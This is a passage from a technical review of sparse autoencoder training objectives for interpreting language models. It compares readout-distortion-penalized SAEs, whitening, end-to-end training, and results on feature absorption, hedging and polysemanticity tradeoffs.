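Deshpande first picked γ by training pairs of SAEs on 25 million tokens at seven values from 0.03125 to 1. Deshpande had decided in advance to use the smallest value that cut distortion by at least 10% without raising NMSE by more than 1%. The smallest value tested, 0.03125, met both conditions, so an even smaller one might have too. Deshpande then used 0.03125 to train three new pairs on 100 million tokens each. Within a pair, the DPSAE and the ordinary SAE started from the same initial weights and were trained on the same tokens in the same order.

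| Pair | Reduction in distortion | 95% interval | NMSE, DPSAE divided by ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 10.2–11.1% | 0.998 |
| 2 | 11.4% | 11.0–11.8% | 0.997 |
| 3 | 10.8% | 10.3–11.4% | 0.999 |

The reductions were measured on 16,384 tokens that were not used for training or for choosing γ, and the NMSE ratios on another fresh sample. Average sparsity also matched to within about 0.01 latents per token. The DPSAEs therefore preserved the average random readout better without increasing reconstruction error or using more latents. The intervals reflect only the choice of evaluation text. With only three pairs, it is much less clear how the result would vary with further training runs.

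NMSE on GPT-2 can be misleading because much of the variance can lie along one direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, so it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. If the same is true at block 8, two SAEs with equal NMSE also have nearly equal total error across the other directions, and Deshpande's comparison remains fair. But a low NMSE would not show that either SAE had reconstructed those other directions well.

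Distortion fell further with a larger γ, by about 24% at γ = 0.25, but NMSE rose by about 7%. The smaller reduction at γ = 0.03125 is more informative about the objective, because a general tradeoff between distortion and NMSE can't explain it.

Deshpande also measured distortion on the finished SAEs with half and double the effective degrees of freedom, with groups of 64 or 256 tokens, and with the tokens shuffled so that neighbors no longer shared a group. The DPSAE kept an advantage in all three pairs under every condition, so the gain isn't specific to the exact groups that the loss used.

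There is little evidence beyond this setting. One pair at block 4 of GPT-2 small passed the 10% threshold, and one pair trained on block 8 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, showed a 9.1% reduction. An attempt with JumpReLU produced no valid comparison. Every version had too many active latents, and as many as half the latents, or slightly more, were dead, meaning they never activated. No other group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026.

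### An average gain with losers

An 11% lower average could mean that every readout improved slightly or that large gains outweighed losses. Deshpande drew 4,096 random targets for each group of tokens and compared the two SAEs on each target, counting a difference only if it exceeded 5% of the ordinary SAE's mean error. The DPSAE had lower error on 67% to 69% of the targets, and the ordinary SAE had lower error on 9% to 10%. On the remaining 22% or so, the difference was too small to count.

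In every group, the difference between the two distortion matrices had substantial positive and negative eigenvalues. The result in the previous section therefore implies that the ordinary SAE would do better under some task prior in each group. Someone interested in a particular target cannot infer from the average that a DPSAE will preserve it better.

Which targets gained also varied between pairs. About 32.7% of the targets gained from the DPSAE in all three pairs, close to the 31.8% expected if the pairs were completely independent, and the correlations between pairs were only 0.05 to 0.08. Whether a given random target gained therefore depended mostly on the training run, and the experiment does not identify a stable set of information that ordinary SAEs lose and DPSAEs keep. The readout of a real concept could behave more consistently, or less favorably, than the average of these noise-like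 targets.

### Whether a fixed reweighting would do as well

The distortion term requires solving ridge regressions at every training step. A simpler way to change which errors count most is to multiply the squared error in each direction by a weight fixed before training. If that worked as well, the regressions would be unnecessary.

Deshpande tried two such weightings. The first gives a direction with variance c the weight c/(c + λ)², so dropping the whole direction adds c²/(c + λ)² to the loss, the same levelled-off penalty as in the rank theory. It changed distortion by less than 1% and raised NMSE by about 0.9%. The second, whitening, divides the error in each direction by that direction's variance, so that all directions count equally. It made distortion about 12% worse. That fits the rank theory, in which very weak directions contribute almost nothing to distortion, so effort spent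 reconstructing them is wasted.

Neither comparison controls for reconstruction error, which differed between the weighted SAEs and the DPSAE. Deshpande later tried to fix this by raising the coefficient on the levelled-off weighting, aiming for an NMSE 6% to 8% above the ordinary SAE's, close to that of a DPSAE with a high γ. All five settings instead gave an NMSE about 10% below the ordinary SAE's. Whether a fixed weighting can match a DPSAE remains open.

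In the failed comparison, a loss aimed only partly at reconstruction reached a lower squared error than the plain squared-error loss. This suggests that the ordinary SAE was probably still well short of its best after 25 million tokens, so some of the difference between two objectives may reflect how quickly each one trains. The main comparison ran four times as long, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

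Whitening has done better when applied to the encoder's input. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), Sarawatula and Klindt whitened the activations before encoding them, then reversed the transformation before computing an ordinary squared error. The loss therefore stayed in the original coordinates, whereas Deshpande's control changes the loss and leaves the input alone. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, explained variance fell by about 5%, from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK SAEs. The accuracy of probes limited to one latent rose by about 7%, from 0.75 to 0.81. Sarawatula and Klindt didn't measure readout distortion, so their result doesn't contradict Deshpande's, but it does show that a poor result from whitening in the loss doesn't mean whitening the input will also do poorly.

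Xiao and Wilson (2026) later separated the two changes in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, which studied SAEs trained near a network's final linear layer. This layer turns activations into output scores, so it is a readout the network already contains, and it amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. Training an SAE on the scores therefore builds in a strong, fixed preference for the amplified directions.

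Xiao and Wilson used synthetic data with 16 known factors in eight dimensions to measure how closely the learned atoms aligned with the true factors, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. Training on the amplified scores gave 0.484. Undoing the amplification in the loss alone raised this to 0.628, and undoing it in the encoder's input as well raised it to 0.818. Changing only the loss can therefore miss much of the possible improvement if the encoder's input is still badly scaled. A DPSAE also changes only the loss, but its encoder takes ordinary activations rather than amplified scores, so the effect may not be the same size.

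Removing the amplification helped here because the factors were sparse before the final layer amplified them. When Xiao and Wilson instead generated factors that were sparse in the coordinates of the scores, removing it lowered the result from 0.836 to 0.482. The ratio between the strongest and weakest amplification was the same in both settings, so a researcher could not have told from the final layer alone which weighting to use. The right weighting depended on how the data were generated, which is unknown for a real language model.

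In real models, the choice of training target mainly determined what the SAE preserved. Across 18 combinations of three small language models, three text datasets and two sparsity levels, SAEs trained without the amplification reconstructed the unamplified activations better in all 18, and SAEs trained on the scores reconstructed the scores better in 17. Some of these advantages may also fade with longer training. In a separate test with a six-label output, training the same SAEs for 1,000 passes over the data instead of 60 shrank the gap in explained variance from 0.0198 to 0.0016.

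Despite better reconstruction, the latents were on average worse at detecting labels than the coordinates Xiao and Wilson started from. For each class, they compared the best single latent with the best single coordinate of the unamplified activations, chosen in the same way. The coordinates had the higher average AUROC in all 18 combinations, by margins from almost nothing to 0.18.

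## Whether better readouts gave cleaner features

At matched sparsity and reconstruction error, Deshpande's DPSAEs preserved the average random readout better than ordinary SAEs did. Researchers who want nameable latents would also want concepts to be easier to detect from a few latents. Deshpande tested this on one pair of SAEs and found no improvement, and detection with five latents was slightly worse.

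### The concept test on Pythia-160M

The two SAEs came from block 8 of Pythia-160M, where Deshpande had measured a 9.1% reduction in readout distortion. Each had 16,384 latents, with about 32 active per token, and was trained on 25 million tokens. The DPSAE's NMSE was 0.3% higher and their L0 values differed by about 0.03%, so reconstruction error and sparsity probably explain little of any difference in how well the latents detect concepts.

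The labels came from the 113 yes-or-no tasks of the Gemma-2-9B evaluation mentioned earlier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled them for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and the software package *SAE Probes Benchmark* provides them for testing other SAEs. The tasks include recognizing headlines that ran on a front page, places in Manhattan, happy tweets and athletes who play basketball. Deshpande grouped them into 60 families of related concepts and gave each family equal weight, which keeps a concept with many variants from dominating the average.

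Kantamneni and colleagues' procedure uses the SAE to encode the activation at the last token of each text. It keeps the k latents whose average values differ most between training texts that have the concept and those that don't. It then fits a logistic regression to those latents alone and measures AUROC on new texts. Deshpande did this with k = 1, 2 and 5, using ten random seeds for the probes.

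Deshpande had chosen the five-latent result as the main one in advance. With five latents, the DPSAE's average AUROC was 0.0039 lower (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower), which means about four more ranking mistakes per thousand pairs of examples. It showed no gain with one or two latents either. The DPSAE did better in 29 of the 60 families, so its average was probably lower because its losses were larger than its gains, rather than much more frequent.

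Deshpande also fitted probes to the full codes and to the reconstructions, without limiting the number of latents. The differences between the two SAEs were close to zero. The DPSAE had therefore kept the concepts, but its lower distortion had not made them noticeably easier to detect from the reconstruction. One possible reason is that the distortion measure averages over noise-like targets, while the benchmark's labels are based on meaning. Another is that AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks new examples, so many changes in a readout's predictions don't affect it.

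The DPSAE's reconstructions held almost no extra usable information about these 113 concepts, so there was little extra for a few latents to concentrate. This limits what the test can show about whether better readouts produce cleaner latents. An objective that clearly improved the readouts of real concepts would test this more directly.

### How much one pair can show

A single pair of SAEs is enough to refute the claim that lower average distortion always concentrates concepts, but not to show that DPSAE training generally makes concentration worse. The 95% interval comes from resampling the 60 families, so it reflects variation across concepts but not across training runs. All ten probe seeds gave a negative average, from −0.0066 to −0.0009, but they don't count as ten replications because they used the same two SAEs.

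Variation between training runs could easily matter here. On GPT-2 small, which random targets gained from the DPSAE depended mostly on the run. Two ordinary SAEs trained from different starting weights might also differ by 0.004 in average AUROC, but Deshpande didn't measure this. Training was also short, and ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 were probably still far from their best after 25 million tokens.

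Because the main result did not improve, Deshpande trained no further pairs and did not collect the texts that activate each latent or have a language model label them. The test therefore measures concept concentration, not nameability. The DPSAE's latents could respond to more coherent sets of texts without being better detectors of these 113 concepts, though there is no evidence that they do.

The prior was also isotropic, so training gave no special weight to the readouts of nameable concepts. A researcher could instead build a task prior from concept labels. Deshpande has tested structured priors only on synthetic data, and lists priors built from real prediction tasks as future work. Such a prior might well make concepts easier to detect from the full reconstruction, but it would still not specify which of the SAE's latents should represent them.

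### Why the readout term does not favor clean latents

Readout distortion depends only on the reconstructions, so adding it to the loss affects each latent only through its contribution to the reconstruction. When two codes give the same reconstruction, the choice between them depends on the sparsity rule.

In a constructed example of the problem, one of four tokens carries concept 1, another carries concept 2, a third carries both, and the last carries neither. The concepts have perpendicular unit directions v₁ and v₂, and each token's activation is the sum of its concepts' directions. One dictionary contains only the atoms v₁ and v₂, while a second also contains an atom for their combination, v₁ + v₂.

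| Token carries | Activation | Code with atoms v₁, v₂ | Code with atoms v₁, v₂, v₁ + v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | v₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Concept 2 | v₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Both | v₁ + v₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average L0 | | 1 | 0.75 |
| Best one-latent AUROC for concept 1 | | 1 | 0.75 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, so squared error and readout distortion are zero for both. Even a task prior that put all its weight on concept 1 could not distinguish them.

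However, the codes differ a great deal as concept detectors. With two atoms, the first latent is active on exactly the two tokens that carry concept 1. With three atoms, it is active on only one of them, because the combined latent is active instead when both concepts are present. The first latent's AUROC is calculated by comparing each of the two tokens with concept 1 against each of the two without it. The latent ranks the token that carries only concept 1 correctly both times. It is zero on the token with both concepts and on the tokens without concept 1, so the other two comparisons are ties and count half each. The AUROC is therefore (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.75, and no other single latent does better. A probe that adds the first and third latents detects concept 1 perfectly, so the code keeps all the information about concept 1 but spreads it over two latents.

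An ordinary SAE encoder can produce the three-atom code. If x₁ and x₂ are the activation's coordinates along v₁ and v₂, the latents are ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). (Scaling the combined atom to length one would multiply its latent by √2, which affects neither L0 nor AUROC.)

Sparsity favors the three-atom code, and under a tight limit the readout term can favor it too. If TopK allows only one active latent per token, the two-atom dictionary has to omit one concept from the token that carries both. If it omits concept 2, the squared error on that token is 1, and with nλ = 1 the ridge prediction for concept 2 there falls from 0.75 to 0.33. The three-atom dictionary still reconstructs every token exactly, so adding the distortion term to the loss would strengthen the preference for it, even though it detects concepts less cleanly.

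The example exaggerates how much an SAE gains from combining concepts. Each concept appears on half the tokens, so the combined atom saves 0.25 active latents per token. If two independent concepts each appeared on 1% of tokens, they would occur together on one token in 10,000, and the combined atom would save only 0.0001 active latents per token. A separate atom for every combination would also quickly fill the dictionary, since ten concepts have 1,023 possible combinations. The saving is larger for concepts that often occur together. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, mentions that SAEs learn such combinations in toy models and lists as an open problem whether they also do so in language models.

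An objective needs some preference about the latents themselves to favor the two-atom code. Deshpande contrasts the DPSAE with Guided SAE, a supervised method that ties labelled concepts to designated latents. Guided SAE acts directly on how the code is divided, but someone must first choose and label the concepts.

### Effects on the unchanged network

Better readouts could have benefits besides cleaner latents. A researcher who uses an SAE to study a network's computations also wants the later layers to behave normally when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Low distortion does not guarantee this, because those layers have fixed weights.

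Deshpande inserted the reconstructions from the three main pairs after block 8 of GPT-2 small and ran the rest of the network on 2,048 new passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. Deshpande measured the KL divergence between the network's original next-token probabilities and those it produced from the reconstructions. This is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

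A second test used indirect object identification, in which the network predicts who receives something. For example, the correct next word after "Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom gave the keys to" is "Anna". The original network predicted the right name on all but 7 of 2,048 such prompts.

| Pair | KL divergence, DPSAE divided by ordinary SAE | Change in indirect-object accuracy with the DPSAE |
|---|---|---|
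| 1 | 0.991 | −2.39 points |
| 2 | 0.974 | −0.88 points |
| 3 | 0.978 | −1.51 points |

On ordinary text, the DPSAE disturbed the output slightly less in every pair. Deshpande designed the test only to check that the DPSAE was no more than 1% worse, and it passed easily. The improvement is therefore a secondary finding, although the 95% intervals for all three ratios lie below 1.

On the indirect-object prompts, the DPSAE did worse than the ordinary SAE in every pair, with 18 to 49 more wrong answers out of 2,048. Those intervals also exclude zero. The DPSAE also distorted the network's margin between the right and wrong names more.

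These results are compatible because a narrow task contributes little to an average over web text. The later layers may use particular directions to track who did what, and the isotropic prior gives those directions no extra weight. In each group of tokens Deshpande examined, some targets did worse under the DPSAE, and the signals needed for this task may be among them. This explanation is untested, since Deshpande didn't trace the errors to particular directions. A researcher studying one specific behavior should test it directly, because neither average distortion nor average output divergence would have revealed this loss.

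### Training on the network's output

Another approach is to include the network's own output in the SAE's loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced this as end-to-end training in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They argued that an SAE trained on squared error can use much of its capacity for patterns in the data that hardly affect the network's predictions.

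The basic end-to-end SAE is trained without squared error. Its reconstruction passes through the rest of the frozen network, and training minimizes the KL divergence from the original output plus an L1 penalty. Because this objective can be met by an unusual route through the later layers, a second version also penalizes squared error at each of those layers. Neither version requires an accurate reconstruction at the layer where the SAE sits.

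On GPT-2 small, both versions needed far fewer active latents than a standard SAE. At the same L0, they raised the network's prediction loss by less than 45% as much. But the basic version learned quite different latents when trained from another random seed, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. The version with the later-layer terms was about as consistent across seeds as standard SAEs.

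Output training is insensitive to some properties of the activation, just as readout distortion is insensitive to rotations. The later layers rescale activations before using them, so an activation's overall length matters less. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the basic version's reconstructions averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. The objective also changed which directions received latents. One cluster at layer 10 contained 593 latents from a standard SAE and two from the SAE with later-layer terms. These latents all pointed away from the direction of greatest variance. Braun and colleagues judged that this direction had little effect on the network's output.

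Each latent's interpretability score measured how well GPT-3.5 Turbo could predict the latent's values on other texts from a description written by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo described about 200 latents from each SAE, using five texts that strongly activated each latent. Standard SAEs were compared with the version that has later-layer terms, first at similar L0 and then at similar damage to the network's predictions.

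| Layer | Matched on | L0, standard | L0, end-to-end | Change in score with end-to-end training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 18.4 | 17.9 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8 | 36.8 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| 10 | L0 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| 2 | Prediction loss | 73.5 | 36.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| 6 | Prediction loss | 69.4 | 36.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
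| 10 | Prediction loss | 162.7 | 70.2 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

At equal sparsity, end-to-end training made no clear difference. At equal prediction loss it helped in two layers out of three, but there the standard SAEs had about twice as many active latents. In layer 6, both comparisons used the same end-to-end SAE, which scored about the same as the standard SAE with 43 active latents and clearly better than the one with 69. The advantage therefore seems to come from sparsity. End-to-end training helped indirectly, by making a sparser code accurate enough to use.

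Output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as squared-error training in Braun and colleagues' experiments. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that most of this extra time is avoidable. Training on squared error and adding the KL term for only the last 25 million tokens closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original network and the network with the SAE inserted. In most settings this matched or beat full end-to-end training. A very small, rank-2 adjustment to the finished SAE captured more than half of the benefit. This suggests that much of the damage from squared-error training has a simple source and can be corrected without learning a new dictionary.

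Fine-tuning had mixed effects on interpretability. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and scored them on the eight metrics in *SAEBench*. *SAEBench* had already found, across more than 200 SAEs, that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably carry over to practical uses. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, fine-tuning improved the detection of concepts from single latents. It also improved scores on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's location, without altering others. But switching off selected latents in these SAEs became less effective at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

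TopK SAEs changed less, and partly in the opposite direction. Their scores improved for removing spurious correlations but fell on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that L1 SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct less accurately and the L1 penalty shrinks their latents. If so, some of the benefit came from correcting a flaw of the L1 penalty and wouldn't carry over to SAEs trained without that penalty.

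SAEs trained fully end-to-end matched the fine-tuned ones on prediction loss but scored notably lower on several interpretability metrics, including RAVEL and the removal of spurious correlations. Karvonen offers two possible explanations. One is that end-to-end training has to process tokens in their original order, so each batch contains many related activations. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 passages made little difference during fine-tuning, which is some evidence against this explanation, but Karvonen did not repeat the check for full end-to-end training. The other is that the latents may reflect the network's computations more faithfully but be harder to interpret with current metrics, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

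The four-token example also applies to output training. Both of its dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so both leave the network's output unchanged and have a KL term of zero. Training an SAE to preserve the frozen network's computation can change which information the SAE keeps, but the KL term is the same for any two codes that give the same reconstruction.

Google's team later applied Karvonen's kind of fine-tuning to a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, but McDougall and colleagues report no comparison of the SAEs' interpretability before and after. They report that allowing more active latents or using a wider dictionary improved reconstruction on Gemma 3 1B but had little effect on automated interpretability scores.

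Better reconstruction has sometimes come with much better interpretability scores. Delisle and Tan let the dominant direction bypass the SAE, which reduced the unexplained variance in the remaining directions. One language model then described the 100 most important latents, and another used the descriptions to distinguish texts that activated a latent from texts that did not. On Pythia-1.4B, the average AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.732, or from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two language models swapped roles. Scores also rose on GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Probe results on four labelled datasets were also mixed, with changes from −2.44 to +3.13 points depending on the model and task. Each model had only one SAE seed, so some of this variation may be noise, but we can't assume that a change that helps in one network will help in another.

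## Why an accurate sparse code can mix concepts

In the four-token example, adding an atom that represents two concepts together made the code sparser without making it less accurate. Mencattini and colleagues asked when the best code for a dataset has to mix concepts like this, and concluded that it depends mainly on how often the concepts occur together. Their model is highly simplified, but it lets them calculate how much worse a monosemantic dictionary does than the best code.

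### A third quantity besides accuracy and sparsity

In the model, each concept has its own unit vector and is either present in an activation or absent. The activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. A probability distribution specifies how often each combination of concepts occurs.

Because the true directions are known, each atom can be scored on how much it mixes concepts. The score is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the atom and the concept direction it matches best. An atom that points along one concept scores 0, one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5, and an equal mixture of ten scores 0.9. A dictionary's polysemanticity is the average score of its atoms. Mencattini and colleagues call L0 the rate and squared error the distortion, after the information-theory terms for message length and the error in the receiver's reconstruction.

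If the concepts are perpendicular and each latent is either fully on or off, a purely monosemantic code obeys a simple law. For each concept present, the code either spends one latent on it or leaves it out, which adds 1 to the squared error. Provided the code never activates a latent for an absent concept, averaging over the data gives

distortion + rate = average number of concepts present.

In a monosemantic code, each active latent accounts for only one concept, so using one fewer latent adds one unit of error. If 1.5 concepts are present on average and the code uses one latent on average, its average error is 0.5, regardless of how the SAE was trained. A code with mixed atoms can have lower error with the same number of active latents, because one latent can account for two concepts.

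### Three concepts and two atoms

Suppose there are three concepts, i, j and k, and that i and j often occur together. The SAE has two atoms, both of which can be active at once (K = 2). One possible dictionary has separate atoms for j and k. Another has a joint atom for i and j, active only when both are present, and an atom for k.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error with atoms for j and k | Error with a joint atom for i and j, and one for k |
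|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| j | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| k | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| i and j | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| i and k | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| j and k | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| i, j and k | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.50** | **0.30** |
| **Average L0** | | **1.00** | **0.85** |

The separate atoms lose concept i, which is present half the time. Any other pair of separate atoms would also lose 0.50, since j and k are each present half the time. The joint dictionary loses something only when i or j appears without the other, which happens 30% of the time. The joint dictionary is therefore more accurate, and it is also sparser, although its joint atom has a polysemanticity of 0.5.

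The separate atoms satisfy the law because their total, 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50, equals the average number of concepts present. The joint dictionary's total is only 1.15. The difference of 0.35 is the probability that i and j are both present, because one latent then replaces two. To match the joint dictionary's error, a monosemantic SAE would need a third atom and at least 1.20 active latents on average, compared with 0.85.

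In general, the joint dictionary has a lower error than separate atoms for j and k if j appears with i more often than without it. To minimize error overall, it must also have a lower error than the other pairs of separate atoms. Suppose k appears alone in only 10% of activations, and no concept is present in the remaining 25%. The two dictionaries in the table still have errors of 0.50 and 0.30, but separate atoms for i and j now have an error of only 0.25, because k is rare enough to leave out. An SAE trained only to minimize error would then keep the concepts separate. The joint dictionary would still be sparser, averaging 0.60 active latents instead of 1.00.

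### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several narrower latents in a larger SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a lowercase "l". This kind of splitting doesn't necessarily harm interpretability, because both latents are easy to name.

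Splitting has no natural stopping point under an L1 penalty. With unit-length atoms along the two axes, reconstructing the activation (3, 4) takes latents of 3 and 4, which sum to 7. A single unit-length atom pointing in the activation's direction needs a latent of only 5. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with enough atoms, an optimal dictionary can give every distinct direction in the data its own atom. The level of detail in a dictionary therefore depends partly on how many atoms the researcher allowed.

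Feature absorption is more misleading. A latent appears to detect a general concept but stays off for some examples, because a narrower latent already includes the general concept's direction. In another Gemma-2-2B SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected tokens starting with "S" fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect). It stayed off for the token "short", where a latent for that word was active instead.

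They then checked whether the "short" latent carried the missing information. Its atom overlapped with the probe direction for "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the general latent's atom did, but it was about five times as active on this token, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's tendency to give the right first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from its atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

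Absorption occurs because a sparse code can use one fewer active latent when a narrow concept always comes with a broader one. In the four-token example, the combination needed an extra atom because each concept also appeared alone. But "short" never appears without "starts with S", so the atom for "short" can represent both without an extra atom. A test on synthetic data supports this explanation. With four independent concepts and four latents, the SAE recovered every concept. When one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only with another, its atom absorbed the other's direction, and the broader latent switched off whenever the narrower concept was present. This reduces the average number of active latents per activation by 0.05. One of the polysemantic codes in Mencattini and colleagues' three-concept analysis has the same form, although they call it feature splitting.

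Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because their measure counts a case only when the general latent is completely off and one absorbing latent has a much larger effect than any other latent.

Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the data come from true concepts. He asks which pairs of latents can coexist at a minimum of the L1 loss. If a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is, the two can't coexist at a minimum unless their atoms are identical. Replacing them with mutually exclusive categories, such as "labrador" and "dog other than a labrador", can lower the loss. So when an SAE lacks a clean parent latent, we can't conclude that the network lacks the general concept.

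### Hedging when latents run short

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two concepts. If only one concept has a latent, the SAE can mix a little of the other concept into that latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging and demonstrate it with one latent and two perpendicular concepts. The first concept was present 25% of the time, and the second occurred only alongside it, in a fifth of those cases.

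A latent for the first concept alone misses the second whenever it occurs, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. For a latent with no offsets, the best direction includes about 0.24 times as much of the second concept as of the first, which lowers the error to 0.038. This mixture adds a small error when the first concept occurs alone but reduces the error when both occur. The trained SAE learned nearly the same mixture, with a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this, because mixing in the second concept never made the latent fire on more activations. When the second concept was less likely when the first was present, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

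Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent had been compensating for a missing concept, and a new latent then learned that concept, the old latent's atom should change along the new latent's direction. The old atoms moved along the new directions more than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger in narrow SAEs. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption.

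### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can also mix concepts when it has enough atoms but isn't allowed to use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 perpendicular concepts with random correlations, with an average of 11 present at a time. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents and set L0 to 5, 11 or 18.

The SAE recovered the true concepts at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of concepts. At an L0 of 5, the mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct latents had an error of 4.88, so a researcher comparing the two dictionaries by accuracy at equal sparsity would reject the correct one. At an L0 of 18, some latents were again mixtures, but many remained correct.

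When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with too few active latents, at an L0 of 2, and gradually raised L0 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 produced the correct latents. Starting too low seems to lead the SAE into a local minimum that is hard to escape.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, or whether there is one. As a proxy, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, which should rise when many atoms contain the same extra concept. On synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes limited to a few latents performed best near that L0. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

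But 200 is not the best L0 in every case. For Gemma-2-2B, the earlier absorption study found that single latents detected first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. That study used different SAEs and a narrower task, so both results can be right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

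These results may also be relevant to Deshpande's concept test, in which both SAEs had about 32 active latents per token. If that is too few for Pythia-160M, both objectives rewarded mixing concepts, and preserving readouts better would not have changed that. No one has repeated the comparison at a higher L0 to test this.

### How strong the theorems are

Mencattini and colleagues' most general theorem makes no assumptions about concept directions, but it is fairly weak. A stricter limit on polysemanticity only rules out SAEs, so the best remaining one can't have a lower error at the same L0. The error can stay the same, though, so monosemanticity doesn't always reduce accuracy. It stayed the same in the 50-concept experiment at an L0 of 11, where the most accurate dictionary was also the correct one.

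A second theorem gives a lower bound on the number of extra active latents a monosemantic SAE needs, but it assumes that no monosemantic SAE can match the best error at the original L0. The bound applies only where that assumption holds, and the theorem doesn't show that it holds for language models.

The calculation also assumes that concepts are perpendicular and latents are all-or-nothing. Mencattini and colleagues provide some evidence that the tradeoff holds without the first assumption. They trained SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in only six dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, and added a penalty for polysemanticity. Reducing polysemanticity still raised the error or L0.

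The all-or-nothing rule can understate the incentive to mix concepts, because allowing graded latents can change which dictionary performs best. In the three-concept example, suppose the joint latent could be active at half strength when only i or j is present. The reconstruction would then contain half of i and half of j, and the squared error would be ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 instead of 1. The joint dictionary's average error would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. It would beat separate atoms for i and j even when k appears alone only 10% of the time, a case it lost under the all-or-nothing rule.

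The cause of the mixing also depends on another assumption, that the SAE has no offsets. Mencattini and colleagues argue that co-occurrence causes it, not correlation, so even independent concepts should mix if they occur together often enough. Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that for SAEs without offsets, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some activations contain more concepts than the number of latents the SAE can use.

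An offset can make a clean latent more accurate than a mixed one. Suppose an SAE has one latent for two independent concepts, one present 25% of the time and the other 20%. Without an offset, a clean latent for the first concept gives an error of 0.20, and mixing in some of the second lowers it to about 0.17. With an offset, the SAE can keep the latent clean and add 0.2 times the second concept's direction to every reconstruction, which lowers the error to 0.16. The SAEs in the hedging study learned this solution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found no mixing between uncorrelated concepts in a small synthetic test, even with L0 set slightly too low. Correlation therefore matters more in ordinary SAEs, which have offsets, than the theory suggests.

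Finally, these theorems all concern the best possible SAE, and trained SAEs can fall short of it. The SAE that started at an L0 of 2 ended with wrong latents at a setting where the correct latents can reconstruct the data almost perfectly, so correcting them should also have improved reconstruction. Deshpande's briefly trained SAEs could probably have improved too. An SAE that falls short of the optimum can gain both better reconstruction and cleaner latents, and one SAE with a spatial prior has achieved both.

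### Interference between latents

An SAE can mix concepts even when their directions in the network don't overlap. In Mencattini and colleagues' model, the concept directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, yet the best dictionary can still mix the concepts. Another line of research attributes mixed or noisy latents to interference, usually measured by how much the latents' atoms overlap. Overlap between the network's concept directions can make an SAE's task harder.

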